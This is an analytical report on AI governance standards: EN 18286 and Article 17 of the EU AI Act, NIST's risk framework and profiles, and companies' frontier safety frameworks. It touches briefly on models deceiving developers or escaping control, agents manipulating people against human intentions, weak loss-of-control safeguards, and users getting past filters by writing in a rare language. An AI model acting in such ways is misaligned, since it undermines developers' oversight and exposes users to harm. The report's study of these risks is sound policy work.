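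The draft does not follow the Harmonized Structure, however. Its clauses run from 4 to 10, but they include "Management responsibility" and "Product realization", which are headings from ISO 13485. Naderi and colleagues also name ISO 13485 as the closest model for the product clauses. The resemblance makes sense because the Act, like the law on medical devices, is part of the EU's product safety rules. A device maker whose product contains AI can add the new requirements to its ISO 13485 system instead of running a second one.

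Article 17 lists thirteen things that a provider's quality system must include. Naderi and colleagues compared six of them with the two ISO standards:

| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Clause in the EN 18286 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | Nothing | 4.4 |
| Design control and testing of each system | Generic clauses on products | Process requirements and optional controls | 8.3, 8.4 |
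| Data management | Nothing | Optional controls | 8.5 |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Nothing | Review of the organisation's performance | 9.4 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing | 9.5 |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Nothing | 7.3 |

BSI sells certification to all three standards, so it has some interest in the gaps looking large. The table's entry on incidents is too harsh, because ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on telling users about them. But a firm may leave that control out if it can justify doing so, and the control does not cover reports to a government. The table is right about the main point, that neither ISO standard includes the parts of Article 17 that deal with the state.

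The most important change is to the definition of quality. ISO bases it on the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while the CEN-CENELEC draft defines it as meeting every legal duty that the Act places on providers. Providers must therefore consider people like the rejected job applicants, whom a firm following ISO 9001 could leave out. The draft also covers systems that a provider builds for its own use.

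### Two requirements and how a firm could fail them

Under Article 17, a provider must have procedures for testing its system before, during and after development, and must set how often to run the tests. The standard covers this in its clause on verification and validation. Suppose the recruitment firm's procedure is to compare rejection rates for men and women every three months. An auditor can ask for the last four results, and if one is missing, the firm has not followed its procedure.

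The requirement is testable but can be lenient, because the firm chooses the interval. If its procedure specified a comparison every three years, the auditor would find the records in order. Article 17 adds that a provider of any size must be rigorous enough to comply with the Act, so an inspector could argue that three years is too long. But the inspector would have no number to cite, whereas a carmaker can cite its threshold for a part.

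Article 17 also requires "procedures related to the reporting of a serious incident", and the law itself sets the deadlines. Under Article 73, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone died. An auditor can pick a complaint from the firm's log and compare its date with the date of the report. If the firm learned of a serious incident on 3 March and had reported nothing by the end of 18 March, it missed the deadline.

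It is difficult to decide which incidents count as serious. A death is easy to recognise, but the Act also includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The recruitment firm could say that it had nothing to report because its software penalised gaps in employment, not women. An auditor would then have to argue about discrimination law before recording a late report.

The draft explicitly requires firms to address risks to fundamental rights, but compliance is also hard to audit because the procedures for consulting the people affected are in an "informative" annex, which only gives guidance. A firm that never consults job applicants might fail an audit for overlooking a risk to them, but not for skipping the consultation.

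### The presumption of conformity

Providers do not have to use EN 18286, but if they build a different quality system, they must be able to show how it satisfies Article 17. EN 18286 is a harmonised standard. Once a harmonised standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still rebut that presumption with evidence that the firm's system falls short, so the Commission's description of such firms as "automatically deemed compliant" is a little too strong.

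The presumption of conformity does not start until the standard is cited. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, said that the standard provides this presumption. BSI's webinar slides from two days earlier correctly described the standard as not yet cited, and the citation came almost three months later.

The presumption also applies only to the quality system, which is what EN 18286 covers. Separate standards will cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These were all still in development as of 21 October 2026, according to *AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The recruitment firm can therefore have a quality system that is legally presumed adequate and still sell software that breaks the law.

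Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, check their own compliance. Notified bodies, the same kind of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants, assess AI in products that already need such a check, such as many medical devices. They also assess some biometric systems, but a provider that fully applies harmonised standards can avoid this. BSI's slides overstate these requirements by telling clients that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will need a third-party assessment.

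For self-assessed systems, normally no one outside the firm will examine the quality system unless a national authority investigates. Testable requirements still help then, because they give the authority something definite to check. But a firm assessing itself has even more reason to be lenient than an auditor it pays, and paid auditors often misreported in the Gujarat trial.

Before citing a standard, the Commission checks it against criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard cannot literally meet the last criterion, and the EN 18286 draft has clauses headed "Competence" and "Resources". Article 17 itself requires resource management, so the Commission had good reason to cite the standard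 anyway. The criteria were evidently designed for standards on products such as toys and lifts.

### Three years from request to citation

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The standard's citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, and the Commission announced it on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

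The high-risk duties were originally due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026. Providers would have had three weeks to implement the standard, with no presumption of conformity. In May 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI to delay the duties, giving the missing standards as one reason. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Providers of stand-alone systems have a little under fourteen months from the citation, while firms moving to the new ISO 9001 have three years to adjust a system they already run.

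The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. But the Commission shares some of the blame. It made its first request more than a year before the EU adopted the Act, so the committee began work while legislators were still changing the Act's text. The amended request arrived in June 2025, only two months before its own deadline. About a dozen officials, some from the Commission's research centre, reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found faults in the requirements' level of detail and in how the standards fitted together.

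The Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Common specifications would have been faster and would have left the choices to a public body, but the Commission preferred to keep industry's expertise and the consensus that comes with a standard.

### Who writes the standards

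Harmonised standards usually deal with technical matters, such as the strength of a cable. In a January 2025 letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that the AI standards were the first harmonised standards to address fundamental rights explicitly. BEUC, the European consumer federation, had already argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that matters such as the definition of fundamental rights should not be left to standards bodies.

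The objection has merit because setting detailed requirements involves political choices. If recruitment software rejects 60% of men and 66% of women with similar qualifications, somebody has to decide whether the gap is acceptable. The standards body makes this decision about discrimination if it sets a limit, and otherwise leaves it to the provider. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* makes a similar point, that CEN and CENELEC must make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

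Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. It had already asked the Commission for the affiliations and for the minutes of the working group responsible for EN 18286, but the Commission replied that it held neither.

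In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weaker evidence of inclusiveness than it sounds, because an independent consultant may work for a technology company, which is why the complainant wanted to know who the clients were. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the only affiliation listed there for each expert is the national standards body that appointed them. A count of experts also doesn't measure who has time to write the drafts.

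The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It added that AI providers could not take part if the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups. That is a good argument against those rules, but it does not explain why company employees should be able to take part without the public knowing who employs them.

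Other interests have some influence. A body representing small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation has led the task group on inclusiveness from the start. The consumer body ANEC has experts in all the working groups. It contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a gain for consumers. But ANEC's EU operating grant averages €1.37 million a year and must cover its work on all standards, not only those for AI.

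On openness, CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a finished draft through the national standards bodies, and that they had done more than usual to publicise the AI work. Their rules keep working documents private, and their code of conduct lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who else took part. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has a right of access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying only after the Official Journal cites a standard, and therefore not to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing those documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

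The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what powers the Commission had to demand more openness.

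The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with meaningful checks on the content of standards and with efforts to involve civil society. But she suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission and came too late for EN 18286, but most of the other AI standards are still being drafted.

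The same secrecy would have mattered less for IATF 16949, because its costs fall on suppliers, who know that their carmaker customers write it. The rejected job applicants do not know who wrote the rules on their behalf.

### General-purpose models

Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk systems, so EN 18286 does not cover general-purpose models as such. The Act regulates those models in a separate chapter with its own duties. A frontier developer comes under Article 17 if it sells a high-risk system, for example a recruitment tool built on its own model. If another company builds the tool, that company is the provider, and EN 18286 affects the developer only through the provider's duty to manage its supply chain. Ford can refuse a supplier's parts, but a small software firm will find it hard to make a frontier developer change how it tests a model.

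A developer could still use the standard voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues examined which clauses would work for a provider without high-risk systems. They judged that an auditor could assess about 47% of the clauses as written and 37% with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% or so, including the strategy for complying with the Act, would have no content. Since the standard defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, a certificate would mean little for a firm that faces few of them. They advise using the standard as a management tool but not as evidence of legal conformity.

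The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and following them would create the same presumption of conformity. But by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which it presents as comparable to a harmonised standard. The Code can help developers show that they comply, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

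## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its profiles

Companies will set up the quality system in EN 18286 because a law requires them to have one. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its users adapt it by writing profiles. Two of these profiles cover general-purpose models, which fall mostly outside EN 18286.

### Building a profile

The framework divides its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into categories, and each category into numbered outcomes. MEASURE 2.6, for example, covers safety evaluation and falls in the second category under Measure. Outcomes describe a finished state, such as documented roles, and are not tied to one stage of a project. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an impact assessment, which a company can carry out while designing a system, training it or using it.

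NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a chapter of the framework, describes three kinds of profile. A use-case profile covers one application, such as hiring. A cross-sectoral profile covers something many industries share, such as large language models. A temporal profile describes how an organisation manages its AI risks now (a current profile) or how it would like to manage them (a target profile).

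Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chain selects the outcomes that matter for this use, such as those on safety (MEASURE 2.6) and privacy (MEASURE 2.10), and might leave out the one on environmental impact. Its current profile records that staff tried the chatbot on 50 questions before launch and that any employee can read customers' chats. In its target profile, pharmacists check 500 answers after every update and only two employees can read the chats. The chain then plans and ranks actions to close both gaps. It might restrict access first because that takes an afternoon, or begin with checking answers because a wrong dose could kill a customer.

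NIST prescribes no template and leaves the ranking to the user. It also lets the user choose the target, so the pharmacy chain could close its safety gap by deciding that 50 questions were enough. ISO 9001 also lets firms choose their own quality objectives, but an ISO auditor would at least check that the objectives exist.

### The Generative AI Profile

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 directed NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or other content. The result was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

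- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- leaks and misuse of personal data
- environmental damage from heavy computing
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform
- people's excessive trust in AI systems, aversion to them or emotional attachment to them
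- misinformation and disinformation, which NIST files under "information integrity"
- cyberattacks, both with the help of models and against them
- infringement of copyright and other intellectual property
- obscene or abusive images, including those of children
- data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace

NIST listed only risks for which it saw existing evidence and left out "speculative" ones that might arise in more advanced systems. That limit was defensible in July 2024, but it leaves the list with no entry for a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control. Some of the evidence is also out of date. On biological weapons, NIST cited studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine could provide, but those studies tested much weaker models than today's.

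Most of the document consists of tables. Each one opens with an outcome from the framework and lists suggested actions under it, numbered by outcome. For example, GV-1.3-007, the seventh action under GOVERN 1.3, is to plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Tags link each action to the risks it addresses. A line under the table names the kinds of work involved, such as development or deployment.

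A few of the actions are close to testable. Under GOVERN 1.3, NIST suggests writing a plan for testing dangerous capabilities "before developing highly capable models", and an assessor could compare the plan's date with the date training began. Under MEASURE 1.3, it suggests verifying that the people who conduct exercises such as red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) do not also develop the model, which an assessor could check by comparing two lists of names. FDA had a similar rule for design reviews of medical devices but dropped it when it adopted ISO 13485.

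NIST attached actions to only some of the framework's outcomes. It drew mainly on a public working group that covered governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). These topics influenced even the tables on other subjects. Four of the nine security actions under MEASURE 2.7 mention provenance, including one to survey users about whether content seems authentic. Only one of the nine mentions exposure of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it.

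The profile selects outcomes and adds actions, but it does not rank the actions. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked NIST to sort the actions by how mature an organisation and its technology had to be. It did so because some developers did not yet have an internal audit function or defined levels of risk tolerance, and some tools for identifying AI-generated content did not work well enough to use immediately. NIST published the final tables without maturity levels, so a small firm has to work out for itself which actions to take first.

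President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the profile remained in place. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the profile in June 2026. A copy of the page from January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), credited the order, which the page no longer mentions. The revocation changed little in practice, because NIST had already finished the profile and nobody was legally required to follow it. NIST had planned to add more risks and actions as evidence accumulated, but it had made no changes by early 2026, according to *NIST AI 600-1*, an unsigned reference page.

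### The Berkeley profile

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does rank the outcomes, and it covers the severe risks that NIST had left out. The team, most of whom worked at the University of California, Berkeley, published a first version in 2023. Version 1.1, from January 2025, incorporates many of NIST's actions for generative AI. The team expected to update the profile about once a year, but no later version seems to have appeared.

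The profile is mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Companies that build products on such models, evaluators and regulators can also use it. It covers models that a developer keeps for its own staff, since anyone with access could misuse them. Under ISO 9001, by contrast, it is doubtful whether such a model counts as a product. The profile does not cover small AI systems with a single purpose.

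Barrett and colleagues treat eleven outcomes as the minimum that users should achieve:

| Outcome | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Take on the risk work that they are best placed to do |
| GOVERN 4.2 | Report risks to users, regulators and others, for example in published system cards |
| MAP 1.1 | Identify foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts |
| MAP 1.5 | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk |
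| MAP 5.1 | Identify possible severe or catastrophic impacts |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Track important risks that nobody can measure yet |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Check all of these steps before each major decision to proceed |
| MANAGE 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 | Reduce risks throughout the model's life |

NIST's profile leaves each organisation to decide which actions apply to it, so a developer and a pharmacy chain that uses its model could each assume that the other had checked for dangerous advice. Under GOVERN 2.1, Barrett and colleagues assign each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, or has much more of them than others in the supply chain. Only the developer can examine the training data, while the pharmacy chain knows better which medicines its customers ask about.

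The guidance on reducing risks is also fairly concrete. Developers should increase the size of their models in steps and test after each step. Those who plan to make a model's weights public should first release the model in a controlled form and wait to see whether serious problems emerge, because they cannot recall the weights once they are public.

Under MAP 1.5, developers should set policies that rule out a "substantial probability" of severe outcomes that they have not adequately reduced. The thresholds can be numerical, descriptive or both, and should reflect widely shared ideas of what is unacceptable as well as the company's own appetite for risk. For example, a company could refuse to develop AI agents that could cause harm through advanced manipulation if there is also a substantial chance that the agents would not follow human intentions and nobody could adequately prevent or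 detect this.

For frontier models, Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. As an invented example, suppose a developer decides not to release any model that can complete 50% of the tasks in a test of weapon-making skills. Its new model completes 35%, and its engineers think a determined user could raise this to 45% with better prompts. That is still under the threshold, but if the developer also wants a margin of ten percentage points, the limit is 40% and the model fails. The profile does not give a threshold or a size for the margin, and it does not define "substantial". An assessor could fail a developer for having no thresholds, but would struggle to show that its thresholds were too high.

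Barrett and colleagues also quote two NIST passages on when to stop that are not quite equivalent. The 2023 framework calls for a halt to development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present", among other cases. The Generative AI Profile describes unacceptable risk as including cases where "large-scale risks could occur". Read literally, the second wording would cover almost any frontier model, since large-scale harm is at least possible with all of them. It is probably a loose paraphrase, but a company that wanted to use it as a threshold would first have to decide how likely the risks must be to count.

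The Berkeley profile's main text follows NIST's numbering, and a separate document matches its guidance to the relevant clauses of the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 23894, ISO's guidance on AI risk. NIST and ISO/IEC 23894 still define risk differently. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, whose general definition of risk would let a developer rank its risks by lost sales. NIST's definition combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which is closer to the medical device standard, although it does not limit the consequences to harm. The Berkeley guidance makes a ranking by sales less likely because it specifies whose losses count, including those of individuals, vulnerable groups and society.

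The profile contains only recommendations, but Barrett and colleagues hoped regulators would draw on it when writing binding rules. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, an article by the Berkeley team in Tech Policy Press, calls for making such standards mandatory for developers of these models.

### One outcome in three texts

MEASURE 2.6 is the framework's outcome on safety evaluation. An organisation that achieves it regularly evaluates its AI system for the safety risks it has identified. Before deployment, it demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of the system's knowledge. Its safety metrics reflect reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times for failures.

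An assessor visiting the pharmacy chain could write a few findings against this text, such as "no record of any safety evaluation" or "no documented risk tolerance", but would find it much harder to fault an evaluation that did exist. The outcome does not specify a test or an interval, so the chain could argue that one evaluation every two years is regular. It could also set its tolerance after seeing the results.

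The Generative AI Profile adds seven actions. They are to:

1. assess the effects on workers who see offensive or violent material during training and maintenance
2. assess the training data for problems such as bias, privacy violations and information about weapons
3. evaluate the safety features of fine-tuned models again if the risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance
4. review the model's outputs, including any code it writes, for validity and safety
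5. verify that the system can monitor its outputs and recover from errors
6. verify that it properly handles requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks or making weapons
7. regularly evaluate whether users can get around its safety measures

The assessor can now ask for specific things, such as the report on the training data or the log of attempts to get around the safeguards. But NIST does not define what it means to handle a malicious request "properly". For example, it does not say which questions about poisons a model should answer, though refusing them all would fail a toxicology student and answering them all would help a murderer.

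The action on fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) is circular. It calls for a new evaluation only once a fine-tuned model is too risky, but a developer finds that out by evaluating the model. The list of relevant work below the table omits development, although an action on training data depends on the developer. None of the seven actions covers response times, which are part of the outcome.

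Barrett and colleagues add red-teaming for safety. They say that for frontier models it should include dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. This is the most testable addition in either profile, because an assessor can ask for the evaluation report and record if it is missing. MEASURE 2.6 is not among the eleven priorities, but its entry refers to the red-teaming guidance under MEASURE 1.1, which is one of them.

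The Berkeley entry also includes suggestions from the Playbook, NIST's collection of advice on applying the framework. One is to test a system under conditions similar to those of past incidents and near misses. For example, if a developer's log shows that users got forbidden answers from its last model by writing in a rare language, an assessor could ask for the test that repeats that incident on the new model. Another suggestion is to practise the incident response plan and measure how long the response takes.

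| | NIST framework | Generative AI Profile | Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | None named | Training data, malicious requests, ways around safeguards | Also red-teaming, dangerous capabilities and conditions like those of past incidents |
| Frequency | "Regularly" | "Regularly", for ways around safeguards | No fixed interval |
| Limit for deployment | Organisation's own tolerance | Organisation's own tolerance | Developer's own threshold, preferably with a margin |
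| Response to failures | Metrics should cover response times | Check that the system can recover | Measure response times and downtime |

Each text names more tests than the one before, but none specifies a result that a model must achieve. The Berkeley entry lists published tests as resources, including WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Developers can choose other tests, so two developers could both follow the entry and produce results that nobody can compare.

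NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, requests public comments on a draft. "Uplift" is how much a model improves what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a White House order of 29 September told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Shared methods for measuring uplift would make results easier to compare, as TL 9000's counting rules did for telephone outages. Developers or regulators would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

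### Other profiles and where they overlap

On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will guide infrastructure operators towards practices to consider when they use AI. It should overlap little with the Berkeley profile, which is mainly for the developers of the models those operators buy.

NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, with comments due by 30 January 2026. It is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which covers the security of any organisation's computers, and not of the AI Risk Management Framework. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the profile adds AI-specific priorities to the Cybersecurity Framework and does not replace any other framework. The National Law Review describes it as building on the AI framework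 too.

The Cyber AI Profile covers some of the same ground as MEASURE 2.7, the AI framework's outcome on security, but under different headings. A company that uses both will have to work out which entries match. The Berkeley profile makes this easier because it already tells developers to protect model weights by following the Cybersecurity Framework or an equivalent.

NIST is also preparing "overlays" for AI, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. A control specifies a safeguard, such as limiting who can log in to a system, whereas an outcome describes a result without specifying how to achieve it. The overlays may therefore be easier to audit than any of the profiles.

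The US State Department issued a profile on AI and human rights in 2024. Barrett and colleagues recommend it for assessing effects on rights such as privacy and freedom of expression. NIST's main page on the framework listed the profile in January 2025 but not in June 2026.

In finance, OCC (2026), from the regulator of US national banks, gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. It has sixteen components, including human oversight, suppliers, testing and internal audit, rather than NIST's four functions. It also has illustrative risk tiers for AI agents. NIST's Generative AI Profile does not treat agents separately, and Barrett and colleagues left them for a future version of their profile.

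A bank that uses a chatbot could therefore consult its regulator's framework, the Generative AI Profile, the Cyber AI Profile and eventually the critical infrastructure profile. The regulator and NIST both cover the risks of relying on suppliers, so the bank might answer similar questions in different formats, much as parts makers once did for Detroit's carmakers. Conflicting demands are less likely, because the bank can ignore any of NIST's voluntary suggestions that conflict with what its regulator wants.

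The bank will probably pay most attention to its examiners, who can follow up on what they find. But voluntary texts can gain force in other ways, as the Capability Maturity Model did through the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Crowell & Moring expect that regulators, federal agencies and people suing a company could treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for whether the company took enough care.

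### The revision of the framework

The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the AI profiles build on, now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. More than sixteen months later, NIST does not seem to have published the revision.

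These instructions affect some outcomes directly. The GOVERN 3 category covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, and MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who assess a system's context. MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI but does not mention climate change, so NIST could keep it. The instructions give NIST no reason to change MEASURE 2.6.

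Deleting references to misinformation would change the Generative AI Profile more than the framework, because one of the profile's twelve risks is largely about misinformation and disinformation, and NIST tagged dozens of actions with that risk. The instruction concerns the framework, but it would be odd for NIST to delete the subject there and keep it in the profile. The Berkeley profile belongs to a university, so its researchers can keep outcomes that NIST deletes.

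Renumbering could cause more trouble than the deletions themselves. If NIST removed GOVERN 3 and renumbered the later categories, GOVERN 4.2, on documenting and communicating risks, would become GOVERN 3.2. One of Berkeley's eleven priorities would have the wrong number, as would every action under GOVERN 4 in NIST's own profile. NIST could avoid this by leaving the number GOVERN 3 unused.

Companies can keep using the 2023 text for as long as they like, because there are no certificates to lapse and no deadline to switch. Users of an outdated AI profile would therefore face a smaller problem than suppliers did in the last years of QS-9000, mainly confusion about which text a contract or policy refers to. They can prevent this by naming the edition and quoting each outcome in full, as the Generative AI Profile does, instead of citing only its number.

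## Frontier safety frameworks and the European Code of Practice

The Berkeley profile asks developers to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out how they manage severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each is one company's text, like the carmakers' old supplier manuals, but it sets rules for the company that wrote it rather than for other firms.

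METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. The companies shared an idea and a rough outline, but unlike Detroit's carmakers, who had ISO 9001, they had no agreed text to build on.

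### How a framework works

A typical framework starts from threat models, which are plausible ways for a model to contribute to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each one, the company defines a capability threshold, an ability that would require stronger protection. It then tests its models, ideally with the prompts and tools that a determined attacker would use, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

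If a model reaches a threshold, the company promises better security against theft of the model's weights and stricter limits on its use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If those safeguards are not ready, it also promises to hold back the release or stop development. Not every company makes all these promises. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

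The thresholds also differ. These are some of the ones for biological and similar weapons in late 2025:

| Developer | What the model would have to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources help that adds severe expected harm | Tools without generative AI |
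| Anthropic ("CBRN-3") | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | No baseline in the threshold |
| Meta ("Critical") | "Uniquely enable" an attack scenario | Whatever else is available |

A model's measured uplift can depend as much on the baseline as on the model's ability. Suppose a developer gives novices a harmless task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. With the tools of 2021, 10% succeed. With today's tools, including competitors' models, 25% succeed, and with the developer's new model 30% do. The uplift is 20 percentage points against the 2021 baseline but five against today's. A company that uses the 2021 baseline would probably strengthen its safeguards, while one that counts only what its model adds to today's tools might not. If every developer measured uplift against the latest tools, each new model could add another five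 points without anyone crossing a threshold.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve documents. They derived 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings. Two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the results. A statement that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

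Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion, was 54%.

| Heading | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
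| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Nearly all the frameworks have the same gaps. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score was 6% for safeguards against loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. For these safeguards, companies mostly described research plans instead of measures.

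The third gap is in risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. No framework sets a firm number for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past a filter, whereas a supplier of gearbox shafts has to meet a much more definite limit.

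Companies also promised little independent checking. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to what an ISO 9001 certificate covers. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful developer that writes little would score badly. They also scored whether a commitment exists rather than whether it is strict, so a company could do well with clear thresholds that are too high to catch anything dangerous. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. Other assessors, who look at more than the frameworks, rank the companies differently. AI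 Lab Watch put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. The gaps that nearly all companies share are better evidence than the ranking.

### Rules that their authors can rewrite

A company can weaken its own framework without outside approval. An older version of Google DeepMind's framework described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The next version replaced this with acceleration "from historical rates". An outsider with the right data could have shown that a model had doubled the 2020–2024 rate, but the new wording is much more open to dispute.

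xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for cyberattacks. In July the company released Grok 4, whose test results exceeded them, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues caution that a change in a public document may not reflect a change in practice. But xAI gave no clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether it had found a flaw in the thresholds or merely found them inconvenient.

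When Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from its framework in February 2026, it published extensive reasoning that critics could answer, but it made the decision alone. By contrast, when the FDA dropped its rule on independent design reviewers, it had to propose the change publicly and respond to objections.

Several frameworks also let a company relax its precautions if its competitors do. Anthropic's 2025 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. The reason is that a cautious company may give up business without making the world much safer. But each company may then treat the least careful one as its standard.

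### Comparison with international risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares five of the frameworks with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, its AI version ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO 14971 for medical devices.

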